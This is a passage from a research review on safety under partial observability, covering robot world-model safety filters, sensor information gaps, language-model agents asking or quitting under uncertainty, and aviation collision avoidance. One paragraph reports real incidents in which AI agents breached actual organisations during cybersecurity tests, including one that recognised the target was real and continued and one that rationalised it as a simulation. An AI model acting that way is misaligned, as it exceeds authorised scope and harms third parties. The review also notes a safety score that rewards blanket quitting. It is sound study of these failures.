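Partial observability also makes the table harder to use, because the table lists true states and the agent may not know which state it is in. After the delivery vehicle hits a child, an investigator can correctly record "child behind the van, keep speed". At the next van, the radar detects nothing, and the vehicle cannot tell whether the entry applies.

The designer could forbid the vehicle from keeping its speed whenever the sensor detects nothing. Over 1,000 vans, this would prevent four collisions but make the vehicle slow down unnecessarily at 931 of them. Weighing the listed states by their probabilities would be less cautious, but it requires the prior and the sensor's error rates, and a table of past accidents provides neither.

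The lava experiment mostly avoided this problem. The agent could not see the lava, but it received a label that identified the arrangement it was in. This is like giving the vehicle an unexplained number for each combination of van and hidden child. After one accident under a given number, the vehicle would have learned what to avoid. Only the very rare arrangements shared a label, so an agent could not tell those apart.

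### Announced and hidden changes

In the 2025 and 2026 studies by Coursey and colleagues, the learning algorithm was told when each task ended, and EWC used that moment to save the weights and calculate F. The changes were also largely visible in the robot's observations. Removing HalfCheetah's leg removed that leg's readings, and the arm's observations always included the mug's position. The difficulty was remembering what to do rather than detecting the changes.

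If the algorithm detected a lost leg only after 100,000 steps, it would save weights that had already begun adapting to the damage, and EWC would then protect them as the weights for an intact body. Coursey and colleagues assumed that the algorithm is told when damage occurs so that they could study memory separately from detection. They suggest that fault-detection software could supply this signal in practice, and leave the effect of detection errors as an open question.

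Other recent work describes its agents as detecting the change themselves. In *Safe Continual Reinforcement Learning under Nonstationarity via Adaptive Safety Constraints*, Tomashevskiy (2026) tightened a simulated car's safety rules according to the traffic as the car merged onto a motorway. Violations averaged 165 without safety rules, 4.8 with fixed rules and 1.6 with adaptive ones, while reward fell from 178 without rules to 119 with fixed rules and 110 with adaptive ones. However, the detector read the traffic conditions directly from the simulator, so this agent, too, was told about the changes. Most of the reduction in violations came from the fixed rules, which needed no detection.

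A later experiment involves something closer to a hidden change. In *Proactive Context-Forecasted Safety Constraints for Nonstationary Reinforcement Learning*, Tomashevskiy (2026) trained a network to infer conditions such as traffic density, the aggressiveness of other drivers and sensor noise from how the car and the traffic moved at the start of each episode. Without protection, a car trained with the DQN algorithm collided in 5.6% of episodes when conditions never changed, and in 19.1% when they had a 50% chance of changing between episodes. With the full safety system, the collision rate stayed below 1%.

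When conditions had a 30% chance of changing, a fixed safety rule reduced the collision rate from 17.5% to 6.7%, and a rule that used the inferred conditions reduced it to 2.7%. Forecasting the next conditions and calibrating the forecasts reduced it to 0.2%. These results suggest that inferring the conditions can make an agent safer, but they come from only three training runs per setting. The results for other road layouts also need checking, because the row for the motorway layout matches the average of the main merging results.

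Tomashevskiy did not separate changes the car's sensors could detect, such as denser traffic, from those it could only infer, and did not measure forgetting. A direct test would change something the sensors do not reveal, such as road grip, without informing the learning algorithm. It would count violations before the agent adapted and again when the old conditions returned.

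## Robot experiments on what learned world models leave out

The simulated robots in the previous section received measurements that a designer had chosen, such as the angle of each joint. Many newer robots instead learn a world model from camera images, as in Safe SLAC. Nobody chooses what goes into the model's internal state, called the latent state. If the latent state leaves out the temperature of a pan, overheating becomes an unmodelled hazard, even if the designer knew about overheating and labelled examples of it.

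### A safety filter inside a world model

A latent safety filter checks a robot's proposed actions using the world model's predictions. It has four parts:

- An encoder turns the latest observation into a latent state z, which is a list of numbers.
- A dynamics model predicts the next latent state from the present one and the robot's action.
- A failure classifier ℓ(z) gives a positive score to safe latent states and a negative score to failures. It learns from labelled images, so the designer doesn't need a formula for a failure such as spilling.
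- A decision rule determines when to override the robot's proposed action.

Nakamura, Peters and Bajcsy (2025), in *Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis*, introduced a rule based on a learned safety value:

V(z) = min{ℓ(z), maximum over a of V(z′)}

Here z′ is the predicted latent state after action a. V is the lowest classifier score the robot will meet if it takes the best available actions from now on. For example, if the score is +2 now but will fall to −1 within three steps whatever the robot does, V is −1. The filter accepts an action if V(z′) is above a small threshold, and otherwise takes the action with the highest V(z′). In a simulated task where a robot arm knocked over two blocks, the classifier detected the failure at step 28, when the blocks had fallen, but V was already negative at step 14, when they began to tip.

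Under the other common rule, the filter simulates the proposed actions a few steps ahead in the world model and switches to a fallback policy if the predicted probability of failure is too high at any step. This rule needs no learned value, but it can only detect dangers that appear within those steps.

### The case for filtering from images

Nakamura and colleagues first tested their filter on a simulated car that had to steer around an obstacle. They started the car from 250 positions where a perfect controller could avoid a collision. The filter that learned from images kept the car safe in 240 of these cases, and one that received the car's exact position and direction kept it safe in 246.

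This suggests that a robot loses little by learning from images when they contain what it needs. The image showed where the car was, and the filter received the car's direction separately, so nothing relevant to safety was hidden.

Nakamura and colleagues then trained a filter for a Franka robot arm that had to pick up an open bag of sweets without spilling any. The world model learned from 1,300 recordings, including 150 with spills. A deliberately poor policy spilled sweets in 11 of 15 attempts on its own and in 4 of 15 with the filter, and three of those four spills were of a single sweet. The filter also worked on bags of other colours but failed to prevent spills from two kinds of bag made of stiffer material. As the researchers note, such a filter can protect only against outcomes that its world model can predict.

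### Wax that overheats without looking different

In *How Well Do Latent World Models Understand Partially Observable Safety Constraints?*, Kim, Nakamura and Bajcsy (2025) tested what happens when the images do not contain enough information. They distinguish two problems. In an estimation gap, the robot cannot tell from its observations whether it is violating a safety limit now. In a prediction gap, the robot can see a failure once it happens but cannot anticipate it from its observations.

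In an experiment designed to create an estimation gap, a Franka arm held a pan of wax on a hotplate. The wax had to stay below 72°C. An infrared camera measured its temperature, while a colour camera showed only whether some of it had melted. One filter was trained on colour images and another on both colour and infrared images, using 180 recordings of the arm lifting the pan. The policy under test left the pan on the hotplate, so the filter had to intervene.

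In 20 trials, the filter with infrared always lifted the pan in time to prevent overheating. The colour-only filter failed to do so in 85% of its 20 trials. It intervened earlier on average than the filter with infrared, but the fallback policy it had learned usually left the pan where it was.

This happens because both the alarm and the fallback depend on the world model. When Kim and colleagues gave the colour-only model a recorded sequence in which the arm lifted the pan, the model wrongly predicted overheating. If the model predicts that lifting the pan is no safer than leaving it in place, training the filter on those predictions doesn't favour lifting.

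In another experiment, a simulated vehicle starts in a hot area and must leave before it overheats, but its colour images show burn marks only after it has left. With infrared images, the filter learned to accelerate out of the area, but with colour images alone it learned to keep the vehicle inside, where it continued to overheat and the classifier never detected a failure. Training rewarded this because the failure score depended on visible damage instead of heat.

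### Rice in an opaque bottle

The researchers created a prediction gap by having the arm tilt an opaque bottle that was either empty or filled with rice. A colour camera could record spilled rice but not the rice inside the bottle. A touch sensor on the arm's finger gave some indication of whether the bottle was full. The world models learned from 650 recordings, half of them with an empty bottle.

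The arm then tilted a full bottle 50 times without a filter, using a policy trained to spill. Before each group of movements, the world models predicted the probability of a spill. For over half the groups that caused a spill, the colour-only model gave a probability below 20%. The model with touch did so for only one group.

The colour-only model was trained on full and empty bottles that looked the same, so a low predicted risk was partly a reasonable average over the two. If half of such tilts are harmless because the bottle is empty, a well-calibrated prediction from colour alone would be about 50%. The model often predicted much less than that, so it was also overconfident.

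### Measuring what an observation reveals

A designer would rather find such gaps before the robot burns something. Kim and colleagues propose measuring the mutual information between an observation X and the safety label Y, which is "safe" or "unsafe":

I(Y; X) = H(Y) − H(Y | X)

The entropy of the label, H(Y), measures how uncertain the label is. If the probability of "unsafe" is p, H(Y) equals −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p), which is highest at p = 50% and zero when the label is certain. H(Y | X) is the average uncertainty that remains after the observation. Dividing I by H(Y) gives the share of the uncertainty that the observation removes, from 0 to 1.

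For the van with a 2% chance of a hidden child, H(Y) is 0.141 bits. A radar reading lowers this to 0.090 bits on average, which removes about 37% of the uncertainty. However, answering "child" after an alarm and "no child" otherwise is less accurate than always answering "no child". The first rule is right for 94.7% of vans and the second for 98%.

The researchers estimated the information by training a linear classifier to predict the safety label from the encoder's output. The estimate is a lower bound, since a better classifier might extract more.

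| Observation | Wax: share of uncertainty removed | Wax: accuracy | Rice: share of uncertainty removed | Rice: accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colour | 0.221 | 87.0% | 0.962 | 99.4% |
| Infrared (wax) or touch (rice) | 0.801 | 96.9% | 0.221 | 83.8% |
| Both | 0.853 | 97.9% | 0.968 | 99.5% |

Kim and colleagues correctly identify the estimation gap in the wax experiment. They say that mutual information separates the sensors more sharply than accuracy does. It is clearly better than ordinary accuracy, but balanced accuracy, which gives safe and unsafe cases equal weight, does nearly as well. Balanced accuracy was 62.6% for colour and 98.3% for infrared, where guessing scores 50%. The wax figures also come from a small sample of 40 recordings, of which the researchers kept only 10%, or four, for the final evaluation.

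Colour scores 0.962 on rice because spilled rice is very clearly visible in the camera images. The measure does not test whether those images can be used to predict a spill.

In a second test, for prediction gaps, the researchers give the world model three steps of a recording, let it predict the next 16 from the actions alone, and check whether the predicted safety outcomes are right. On the wax, the colour-only model was right 83% of the time and the model with infrared 98%. On the rice, the model without touch was right 98.2% of the time and the model with touch 98.5%, although the two had behaved very differently in the robot trials. The model with touch was right in three-quarters of the cases where they disagreed, but those were only about 1% of the total, so a designer who looked only at overall accuracy would have missed the gap.

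### Two remedies and their cost in caution

To deal with the wax, Kim and colleagues tried using an infrared camera only during training, which is cheaper than fitting one to every robot. The world model receives colour images but has to reconstruct both the colour and the infrared images, so it must learn how actions affect temperature.

The table shows the results of 20 trials with each filter. The temperatures are estimated from the brightness of the infrared image, assuming that brightness rises evenly with temperature between 57°C and 77°C.

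| World model | Trials in which the arm lifted the pan | Average temperature at intervention | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colour only | 3 | 69°C | 6°C |
| Colour, with infrared during training | 20 | 67°C | 4°C |
| Colour and infrared throughout | 20 | 71°C | 1.5°C |

Training with infrared taught the filter to lift the pan, but not when to lift it. The information test still gave only 0.15, because reconstructing infrared images in training cannot add information to the colour images the filter uses later. The filter compensated by intervening about 4°C earlier on average, and at much less consistent temperatures, than the filter that could measure heat. It would often stop too soon for a cook who needs the wax at 70°C.

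The lift rate alone is weak evidence that the filter lifts the pan at the right time. A filter that lifted the pan immediately in every trial would also score 20 out of 20, but it would never melt any wax.

For the rice, the researchers kept the world models but changed the threshold for intervening, using conformal calibration on the 50 recorded spills. They set the permitted rate of accepting a spill at 12%. This put the threshold at the sixth-lowest of the 50 predicted probabilities, which was 0.02 for the colour-only model and 0.24 for the model with touch. The arm then attempted 50 pours with a full bottle and 50 with an empty one.

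| World model | Full bottle: filter allowed the pour | Empty bottle: filter allowed the pour |
|---|---|---|
| Colour only | 14% | 18% |
| Colour and touch | 14% | 60% |

Both filters came close to the permitted 12% risk, but the colour-only filter did so by refusing 82% of the harmless pours, compared with 40% for the filter with touch. The colour-only filter's risk and its rate of needless refusals add up to 0.96. Refusing pours at random would give a total of 1, so the colour images gave almost no help in telling a full bottle from an empty one.

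A stricter limit would let fewer spills through, but the colour-only filter would then refuse nearly everything.

### What the camera missed and what the encoder discarded

A latent state can lack information because the sensors never captured it or because the encoder discarded it. *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models* (Mootz, Amani and Akhavian, 2026) separates these two causes using fibres. The fibre of a latent state is the set of physical states that the encoder maps to it. A filter must treat every state in a fibre alike because it receives the same input for each.

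If two physical states produce the same image, every encoder maps that image to the same latent state. Only a new sensor, or a history of observations that differs between the two states, can distinguish them. *Rethinking Safety for Generalist Robots* (2026) gives the example of a robot that cannot detect spoiled milk before serving it because it has no sense of smell. If the images differ but the encoder maps them to the same latent state, a better encoder can distinguish the physical states without new hardware.

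The information test on the wax measures the encoder's output, so a score of 0.221 could mean that the colour image contains little information about temperature, that the encoder discarded that information, or that a linear classifier could not extract it. The first explanation is the most likely for wax, since a colour camera does not measure heat. For a less familiar hazard, a designer should also test a separate encoder trained directly on the images before buying a sensor.

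#### When a filter can detect that its model is wrong

One defence is to make the safety filter more cautious when the world model's recent predictions have been wrong. In *When World Models Lie*, Cao and Bansal (2026) compare each predicted latent state with the one that the encoder infers from the next observation. They use the recent errors to set a radius around the next prediction, and the filter judges the proposed action by the lowest safety value within that radius.

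In one simulation, a car entered a slippery area where it moved 1.5 times as fast as its world model predicted. An earlier filter used disagreement between several networks to detect unfamiliar situations. The networks all made the same wrong prediction, so the filter did not react and the car crashed. The new filter steered the car away when the prediction error rose sharply.

Cao and Bansal also replayed recorded movements of a Franka arm that used a dustpan to throw a tomato into a bin. Across 480 runs with four filters, theirs had the clearest advantage when the camera images arrived late, preventing twice as many failures as the best earlier filter. The method has no formal safety guarantee, and it works only if the error shows up in the observations early enough for the filter to act.

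*Latent Safety Filters* (Mootz, Nili Ahmadabadi and Akhavian, 2026) constructs a system with one visible quantity and one hidden quantity. The encoder keeps only the visible one, which stays constant. The hidden one either stays at zero, which is safe, or starts slightly above zero and grows exponentially, making the system increasingly dangerous. In both cases the world model correctly predicts that the latent state will not change, so its prediction error is exactly zero. No monitor that receives only the latent states and the robot's actions can tell the two cases apart.

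The result depends on the hidden quantity growing without limit and affecting safety without limit. If the quantity shrinks by itself, or if its effect on safety has a ceiling, a large enough margin can still protect the system. The margin for hidden differences, called the fibre defect, is how far safety can fall from a reference state to the worst reachable state in the same fibre. Suppose the same image could show wax at any temperature from 60°C to 76°C, and safety is 72°C minus the temperature. If the reference state is 60°C, the fibre defect is 16°C. The filter would have to subtract all of it, so the image would count as unsafe.

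### Overlap, the least caution a latent state allows

The fibre defect is hard to measure on a real robot because it requires the true state. Mootz, Amani and Akhavian propose a measure, the overlap, that needs only recorded actions labelled "safe" or "hazard". Latent states rarely match exactly, so the method groups similar latent states and actions into cells. The overlap is the share of safe actions that fall in a cell with at least one hazard.

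| Cell | Safe actions | Hazards | Decision needed to miss no hazard | Safe actions refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50 | 0 | Accept | 0 |
| B | 30 | 6 | Refuse | 30 |
| C | 20 | 14 | Refuse | 20 |
| Total | 100 | 20 | | 50 |

Here the overlap is 50%, so a filter that makes one decision per cell must refuse at least half of the safe actions if it is to miss no recorded hazard. It has to refuse every cell that contains a recorded hazard, and refusing a cell also refuses all the safe actions in it. A filter that refuses only those cells achieves this minimum.

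A better encoder can lower the overlap. If the encoder split cell B into one cell with 28 safe actions and no hazards and another with 2 safe actions and 6 hazards, the overlap would fall to 22%. But a single hazard in cell A would raise the overlap to 100%, so one wrong label can change the result greatly.

The overlap also depends on the number of cells. If every recorded action had its own cell, the overlap would be zero for any encoder. The overlap is useful for comparing encoders on the same data with similar cells, but it does not predict how many safe actions a trained filter will reject, because the filter can accept some actions in a cell and reject others.

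#### Three places to put the safety labels

Mootz and colleagues used the overlap to compare three designs in a simulation. A planner pushed a ball through a U-shaped maze with a block in a different place in each episode. The camera images showed the block, but the data on the ball's position and speed, which the encoders received separately, did not include it. If a filter rejected an action, the ball braked.

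- In the first design, the world model learns without safety labels, and a classifier learns to predict hazards from its latent state.
- In the second, the safety labels also help to train the world model.
- In the third, a separate encoder learns from the images using the safety labels alone, and the planner keeps the original world model.

The researchers calibrated each filter to accept about 2% of hazards. The first four columns of results come from recorded random actions, and the last two from runs with the planner.

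| Design | Overlap | Hazards accepted | Block hazards accepted | Safe actions refused | Goals reached | Runs with a collision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier on the world model | 96–97% | 1.8% | 15.3% | 30% | 39% | 4% |
| Labels in the world model's training | 94–96% | 2.1% | 11.6% | 32% | 32% | 1% |
| Separate safety encoder | 44–46% | 2.1% | 2.9% | 16% | 72% | 7% |

Without a filter, the planner also reached 72% of the reachable goals, but 48% of all runs ended in a collision. The separate encoder prevented most of these collisions without reducing the number of goals reached.

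A filter can meet an overall guarantee and still miss many hazards of one kind. The first filter accepted only 1.8% of all hazards, but more than 15% of those caused by the block. To find out why, the researchers made 600 pairs of scenes that differed only in where the block stood, so that the same action was safe in one and a hazard in the other. The first filter made the same decision for both scenes in every pair. The image showed the block, but the filter's encoder had discarded that information. The filter with the separate encoder decided correctly for both scenes in 86% of pairs.

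Adding safety labels to the world model's training barely helped, perhaps because learning the labels competed with its main task of predicting the next latent state. That design and the first were each trained only once, so it is unclear how much the result would vary between training runs.

More information does not always reduce refusals either. The same small classifier refused 26% of safe actions when given the exact positions of the ball and block, compared with 16% when given the separate encoder's output. The encoder had learned to represent the information in a way that made hazards easier to recognise.

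The separate encoder had the fewest refusals but the highest collision rate of the three over a whole run, at 7%. This may be partly because the other filters stopped the ball in more than 60% of the runs with a reachable goal, which gave it fewer chances to hit anything. The 2% limit applies to each hazardous action like those in the random recordings, and Mootz and colleagues leave extending it to a planner's own actions for future work.

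### Naming a new danger with a picture

The filters described so far protect against one kind of failure, which the designer chooses before training, but a household robot may need to avoid different things on different days. *AnySafe* (Agrawal, Seo and colleagues, 2025) lets the user specify a new constraint by giving the robot an image of what it must avoid, such as sweets in a particular part of a table.

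The system encodes the image as a latent state z_c and measures how similar the robot's current latent state is to it. Before the comparison, an extra network, the projector, converts both states into a form in which similarity reflects the chosen kind of failure. For the table, the researchers trained the projector to reflect where the objects were. Conformal calibration sets how similar two states must be to count as the same failure. During training, the safety value learns to avoid failures specified by images drawn at random from the recordings, so it can accept a new image later without retraining.

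In a car simulation, this filter kept the car safe from 92.4% of the starting positions where safety was possible, compared with 90.8% for a filter trained on one fixed obstacle and 83.6% for this filter without the projector. The researchers also replayed 30 recorded sweeps on a Franka arm, which pushed sweets across a table towards different forbidden areas. The filter almost always kept the sweets far enough away. It also recognised a forbidden area between two of those used to train the fixed filters, which none of the fixed filters recognised.

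This solves a different problem from the one with the wax. Suppose a user gives the robot a colour image of wax at 75°C, and wax at 65°C looks the same. The two have the same latent state, which is all the projector receives, so it cannot separate them. Their similarity is therefore perfect, and the filter must forbid both or allow both.

The same applies when the encoder discards something the camera captured. If a user showed the first maze filter a picture of the ball about to hit the block, its encoder would keep the ball's position and lose the block. The filter might then keep the ball away from that part of the maze wherever the block stood, and fail to stop the ball from hitting the block anywhere else. A picture helps the user choose among dangers the latent state already represents. Agrawal and colleagues also limit their claims to images like those in the world model's training,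 so the claims would not cover a completely new kind of danger, even if it were easy to see.

### What a few tasks on one kind of arm can establish

The robot experiments all used Franka arms on short tabletop tasks. They show that these gaps can make a real robot unsafe, since one clear example is enough to establish that. The difference between 3 lifts in 20 and 20 in 20 is far too large to be chance, and the two filters differed mainly in whether they had infrared images. The Skittles result, 11 spills in 15 attempts against 4 in 15, is less certain, because chance alone would produce a difference at least that large, in either direction, about 3% of the time.

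The experiments cannot show how common such gaps are, because the researchers chose tasks that would produce them. They also cannot show that the failure rate is low. Kim and colleagues report 20 successes in 20 trials, but their 95% confidence interval for the lift rate still extends down to 80%.

Those 20 trials also tested only one trained filter. Training was somewhat unstable, so the researchers saved several versions of each wax filter along the way and reported the best. Another training run might give a worse filter, and more trials with the same filter would not reveal this.

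The trials were also short. Each wax trial ended once the arm had lifted the pan or the classifier had detected a failure, and each rice trial ended at a spill or when the filter took over. A robot that cooks would have to put the pan back, keep heating the wax and decide again when to lift it, perhaps dozens of times a day. None of these trials tested whether the filter would still work after its first intervention.

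## Tests of language-model agents with partial information

A language-model agent works in a loop. The model reads the user's request and a record of earlier commands and replies, then writes a command for a tool such as an email program or a payment system. Software runs the command and adds the tool's reply to the record, which the model reads before writing its next command. The model observes the accounts, files or machines it changes only through text about them.

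*PABU* (2026) describes this loop as a POMDP. The true condition of the accounts and files is the hidden state, the tool calls are actions, and the replies are observations. Unlike the planners in earlier sections, such an agent usually has no transition or observation probabilities, so it has to use its training and the tools' replies to guess how the tools behave.

The messages a tool returns can mislead a language-model agent. Suppose an agent deletes a customer's old orders and the tool returns "done". It would return the same message if the orders belonged to another customer with the same name. *Look Before You Leap* (2026) calls such a mistake a silent failure, because nothing alerts the agent and the error carries over into later steps. The paper proposes a simple automatic check before each action takes effect, much like the safety filters on robots.

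### A transcript instead of a belief

The agent's memory is normally the transcript. A complete transcript contains everything needed to compute a belief, but no part of the loop computes it. Chattopadhayay and Halder (2026) argue in *Belief-State Engine* that the agent's choices therefore depend on the wording and order of the text. In the van example, an alarm and a silent reading with independent errors lead to the same belief in either order, but a language model receives different text for each order and may act differently.

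They link this to three common failures: agents commit to one explanation while the evidence is still ambiguous, become certain after a single informative observation, and change their behaviour as the transcript grows. Storing conclusions instead of the full transcript can make things worse. *Belief Memory* (2026) points out that existing memory systems turn noisy observations into settled facts. After a radar alarm, such a system might record "child behind the van", even though most of the alarms are false.

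*Do Multi-Agent LLMs Explore Each Other?* (2026) measured early commitment by having agents choose between two helpers 50 times in each of 30 runs. The agents typically settled on one helper within the first few rounds and stayed with it, and in many runs it was the worse one. A standard algorithm that occasionally retries the other option mostly chose the better helper.

A false belief about the situation has also led to real harm. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (July 2026) reports that three models breached three real organisations during tests whose prompts wrongly described a simulation without internet access. A realistic target was not clear evidence against the prompt, but stronger signs that the targets were real appeared during the runs. Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was real and continued. Mythos 5 suspected that its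 target was real but talked itself into believing it was in a simulation. A newer research model concluded that its target was real and stopped. The six runs covered three different scenarios, so they are not a controlled comparison of the models, but the Opus 4.7 runs show that an agent can work out the hidden state correctly and still act unsafely.

Chattopadhayay and Halder's remedy is a separate program that performs the Bayesian update and gives the language model only the resulting probabilities. They report higher rewards and better-calibrated beliefs on the tiger puzzle and a simulated network attack. However, the program needs a complete POMDP model, which nobody has for a company's email and files. *Agent-BRACE* (2026) avoids this requirement by training one model to write a list of claims with probabilities and another to act on the list. The first model estimates those probabilities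 itself, so they can be wrong.

### Paying for information on a changing grid

*From Task Solving to Robust Real-World Adaptation in LLM Agents* (Pezeshkpour and Hruschka, February 2026) tested five models on a grid game. The agent must collect three keys and leave through a door within a fixed number of steps, such as 200. It sees only the 5 × 5 block of cells around it, and up to 20% of those cells may be misread. Hazards spread to neighbouring cells, the rules of movement change every 25 steps, and every 50 steps the game moves the agent elsewhere on the grid.

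The agent can use energy to see further for one step ("scan") or to reveal hidden cells nearby ("measure"). It can also interact with "rule tiles", whose effects it does not know. When the agent's energy is high, a rule tile produces a key half the time. When its energy is low and there is a hazard next to the tile, the tile becomes a hazard.

Each model played 50 games on each grid size. The last two columns are averages over the games the model won on the largest grid.

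| Model | Won, 6 × 6 | Won, 8 × 8 | Won, 10 × 10 | Steps | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 48% | 40% | 26% | 85 | −28.3 |
| GPT-5 mini | 34% | 22% | 30% | 42 | −2.2 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 50% | 28% | 38% | 73 | −22.3 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 48% | 42% | 32% | 53 | −8.8 |
| Qwen3-235B | 2% | 0% | 0% | – | – |

GPT-5 mini spent much more on information early in the game than the other models. When it won, it took the fewest steps on every grid size, and it had the best scores on the smallest and largest grids. But it won only 43 of its 150 games, compared with 57 to 61 for GPT-5.2 and the two Gemini models. The scores leave out lost games, so they may also omit penalties from the games that went worst.

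Looking may have had larger downsides than the agents could tell. The standard grid contains only two visible keys, so the third has to come from a rule tile or a hidden cell. An agent that uses its energy to look is less likely to get a key from a rule tile, and its moves fail more often.

Qwen3 hardly looked at all, spent most of its energy interacting with tiles, and won only one of 150 games. It was also the only model without a reasoning mode, and the prompt told every model to output only a single action. Its poor result may therefore be due more to a lack of room to reason than to a general tendency not to look.

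With 50 games per size, each win rate is uncertain by up to about 14 percentage points, so the order of the top four models is not reliable. Other tests varied one difficulty at a time. Moderate noise, for example, seemed to help GPT-5.2, but these tests used only five games per setting, so a single game changed the result by 20 percentage points.

### Testing assumptions before planning

An agent can also be wrong about what its own actions do. Fang and Ke (2025), in *Information Seeking for Robust Decision Making under Partial Observability*, a paper from October 2025, designed a method called InfoSeeker for this problem. It prompts a language model to work in three stages:

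1. The model reviews what has happened, identifies what it is unsure of, and proposes actions to test its assumptions.
2. It carries out those actions and summarises the results.
3. It writes a plan based on the summary and tries it. If the plan fails, it starts again from the first stage.

For example, a miscalibrated robot arm might always stop a fixed distance from where the agent sends it. InfoSeeker moves the arm to a few places, compares where it stops with where it was sent, and corrects later commands. The planners that Fang and Ke used for comparison react only after a plan has failed and often repeat the same mistake.

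The table gives success rates on simulated tasks with a hidden disturbance. "Best other" is whichever of four existing planners did best on that task.

| Disturbance | Gemini Flash 2.0: best other | InfoSeeker | GPT-4o: best other | InfoSeeker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arm stops off target | 6% | 80% | 12% | 22% |
| Robot's steering reversed | 18% | 46% | 8% | 44% |
| Paint container already dirty | 60% | 80% | 76% | 78% |
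| Paint tubes mislabelled | 6% | 14% | 10% | 36% |
| One stack of blocks, unknown inventory | 22% | 62% | 20% | 34% |
| Several stacks, unknown inventory | 36% | 34% | 50% | 26% |

The 74% gain in the paper's abstract is the difference between 6% and 80% in the first row. InfoSeeker's average gain over the best alternative is 28 points with Gemini Flash 2.0 and 11 with GPT-4o. On the hardest block task, it did worse than the best alternative with both models.

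Warning the other planners about the uncertainty helped very little. On the task with one stack, none of the warned planners succeeded more than 28% of the time, while InfoSeeker succeeded 62% of the time. Much of InfoSeeker's advantage therefore seems to come from making the tests a separate stage.

Fang and Ke acknowledge that their task set is small and handmade. Test actions were also harmless in these simulations, since a misplaced arm or a wasted tube of paint did no lasting harm. An agent cannot safely test whether a payment goes to the right account by sending all the money. *Before Agents Decide* (Liu, Padmanabhan and Viswanathan, 2026) distinguishes this kind of probing from obtaining missing evidence and from rearranging existing evidence to make it clearer. When probing is dangerous, an agent may still be able to ask someone.

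### Asking for the facts that matter

*From Questions to Decisions* (Tang, Fan and colleagues, 2026) tested whether newer models ask the right questions. Its benchmark has 43 planning tasks, such as scheduling drivers or assigning staff. The agent receives a request and incomplete records, while an "operator" knows the missing facts, such as one driver's need to return by 10:00. The agent may ask questions before it submits a plan, and a solver checks the plan against all the facts.

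The solver also calculates how much each missing fact matters. A plan's loss is 1 if nobody could carry it out, and otherwise the fraction by which it falls short of the best plan, up to 1. The value of asking about a fact is the loss that even the safest plan risks without it:

regret = minimum over plans of max(loss if the fact is false, loss if it is true)

As with the radar beside the van, information has value only if it could change the decision. In one task, the agent must choose a blend of ingredients for sweets. Using the true price of glucose syrup lowers the best possible profit from $3,250 to $2,800 but doesn't change the best blend, so the regret is zero. Using the true price of maltose does change the best blend, and the regret is 0.093.

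Tang and colleagues tested four frontier models with a simulated operator calibrated on conversations with people. The first plan was impossible to carry out in 58–98% of tasks when facts were missing, compared with 5–28% when the agent received every fact at the start. The best model's average loss was 0.60 with facts missing and 0.03 with all of them. The models could therefore plan well when they had the facts, but they uncovered only 39–52% of the missing facts that changed the best plan, and 32–41% of similar-sounding facts that did not.

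The rules made asking harder than it often is in practice. The operator answered only questions about specific objects, so the agent could not ask "Is there anything else I should know?" A helpful colleague might answer that question, but would mention only the dangers they thought of.

*Just A Rather Very Intelligent Spoken Agent* (July 2026) found a related weakness in longer office and programming tasks. GPT-5.5 tended to finish plausible work before checking exact identifiers and strict requirements. Claude Opus 4.7 produced more polished results but failed several safety tasks, for instance by not warning the user before working with files that contained secrets.

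### Stopping when unsure

An agent that cannot find out what it needs to know can hand the decision back to the user, much as the agents in the proofs about mentors do. *Check Yourself Before You Wreck Yourself* (Bonagiri, Kumaraguru and colleagues, October 2025) studied this with 12 models and 144 scenarios. In one scenario, a user asks the agent to send all their Bitcoin to the address in a note, but the note contains two addresses. The transfer is irreversible, and only the user knows which address is right.

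Each model ran with three prompts. The ordinary prompt did not mention quitting, and another said that the agent could quit at any time. The strictest told the agent to quit if it could not rule out harm or needed more information, but not to quit if it could first learn more through safe actions. Safety and helpfulness scores range from 0 to 3.

| Model | Safety: ordinary prompt | Safety: strictest prompt | Helpfulness: ordinary prompt | Helpfulness: strictest prompt | Tasks quit under strictest prompt |
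|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 1.01 | 2.22 | 1.05 | 1.03 | 72% |
| GPT-4o | 0.89 | 1.87 | 1.16 | 0.85 | 58% |
| GPT-5 | 1.78 | 2.11 | 1.96 | 1.91 | 12% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.85 | 1.14 | 1.06 | 1.12 | 19% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.45 | 0.41 | 0.78 | 0.81 | 0% |

Across all 12 models, the strictest prompt raised safety by 0.40 on average and lowered helpfulness by 0.03. Merely mentioning the option to quit raised safety by 0.17. With the strictest prompt, the six proprietary models gained 0.64 in safety and lost 0.10 in helpfulness, while the six open-weight models mostly did not follow the instruction and gained 0.15 in safety and 0.04 in helpfulness. The benefit may also be smaller for newer models, since GPT-5 with the ordinary prompt was safer than all but two of the other models with the strictest one.

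Qwen3-32B, one of the 12 language models under test, simulated all the tools' replies and then judged both safety and helpfulness. If it writes an unrealistic reply from a bank, it may also miss the problem when it judges the result, and running more scenarios would not correct this shared error. Tang and colleagues measured how far simulated users can differ from real ones. After a wrong plan, an ordinary simulated user left out the correcting fact in 7% of replies, compared with 43% for real people.

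The scoring also favours quitting. The judge gives the top safety score of 3 to any agent that makes no risky tool call, including one that quits every task immediately. Bonagiri and colleagues also measured helpfulness, but every scenario was designed to contain a risk, so the study cannot show how often the same instruction would make an agent abandon a harmless task.

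## Systems in service and accident investigations

Airliners have carried automatic collision-avoidance systems since the 1990s, so aviation has a long record of how designers balance missed dangers against false alarms. A language model that abandons a harmless task wastes some of its user's time, but too many needless warnings may lead a pilot to stop trusting the ones that matter.

The system in use today is the Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS). It sends radio signals to the transponders of nearby aircraft and works out their distance, altitude and rough direction from the replies. It can issue a traffic advisory, which tells the pilots to look for another aircraft, or a resolution advisory, which tells them to climb, descend or limit their vertical speed. *Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (Katz, Moss and colleagues, 2025) describes TCAS as the last layer of protection,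 after the design of flight routes and the instructions of air traffic controllers.

### Rules based on a single forecast

TCAS projects the paths of both aircraft forward in straight lines. If the projected paths will soon bring the aircraft too close, it simulates a climb and a descent, assuming that the pilot responds after five seconds, and picks the direction that gives more separation. It then chooses the gentlest advisory in that direction that leaves enough room. Many other rules handle sensor noise and later changes to the advisory.

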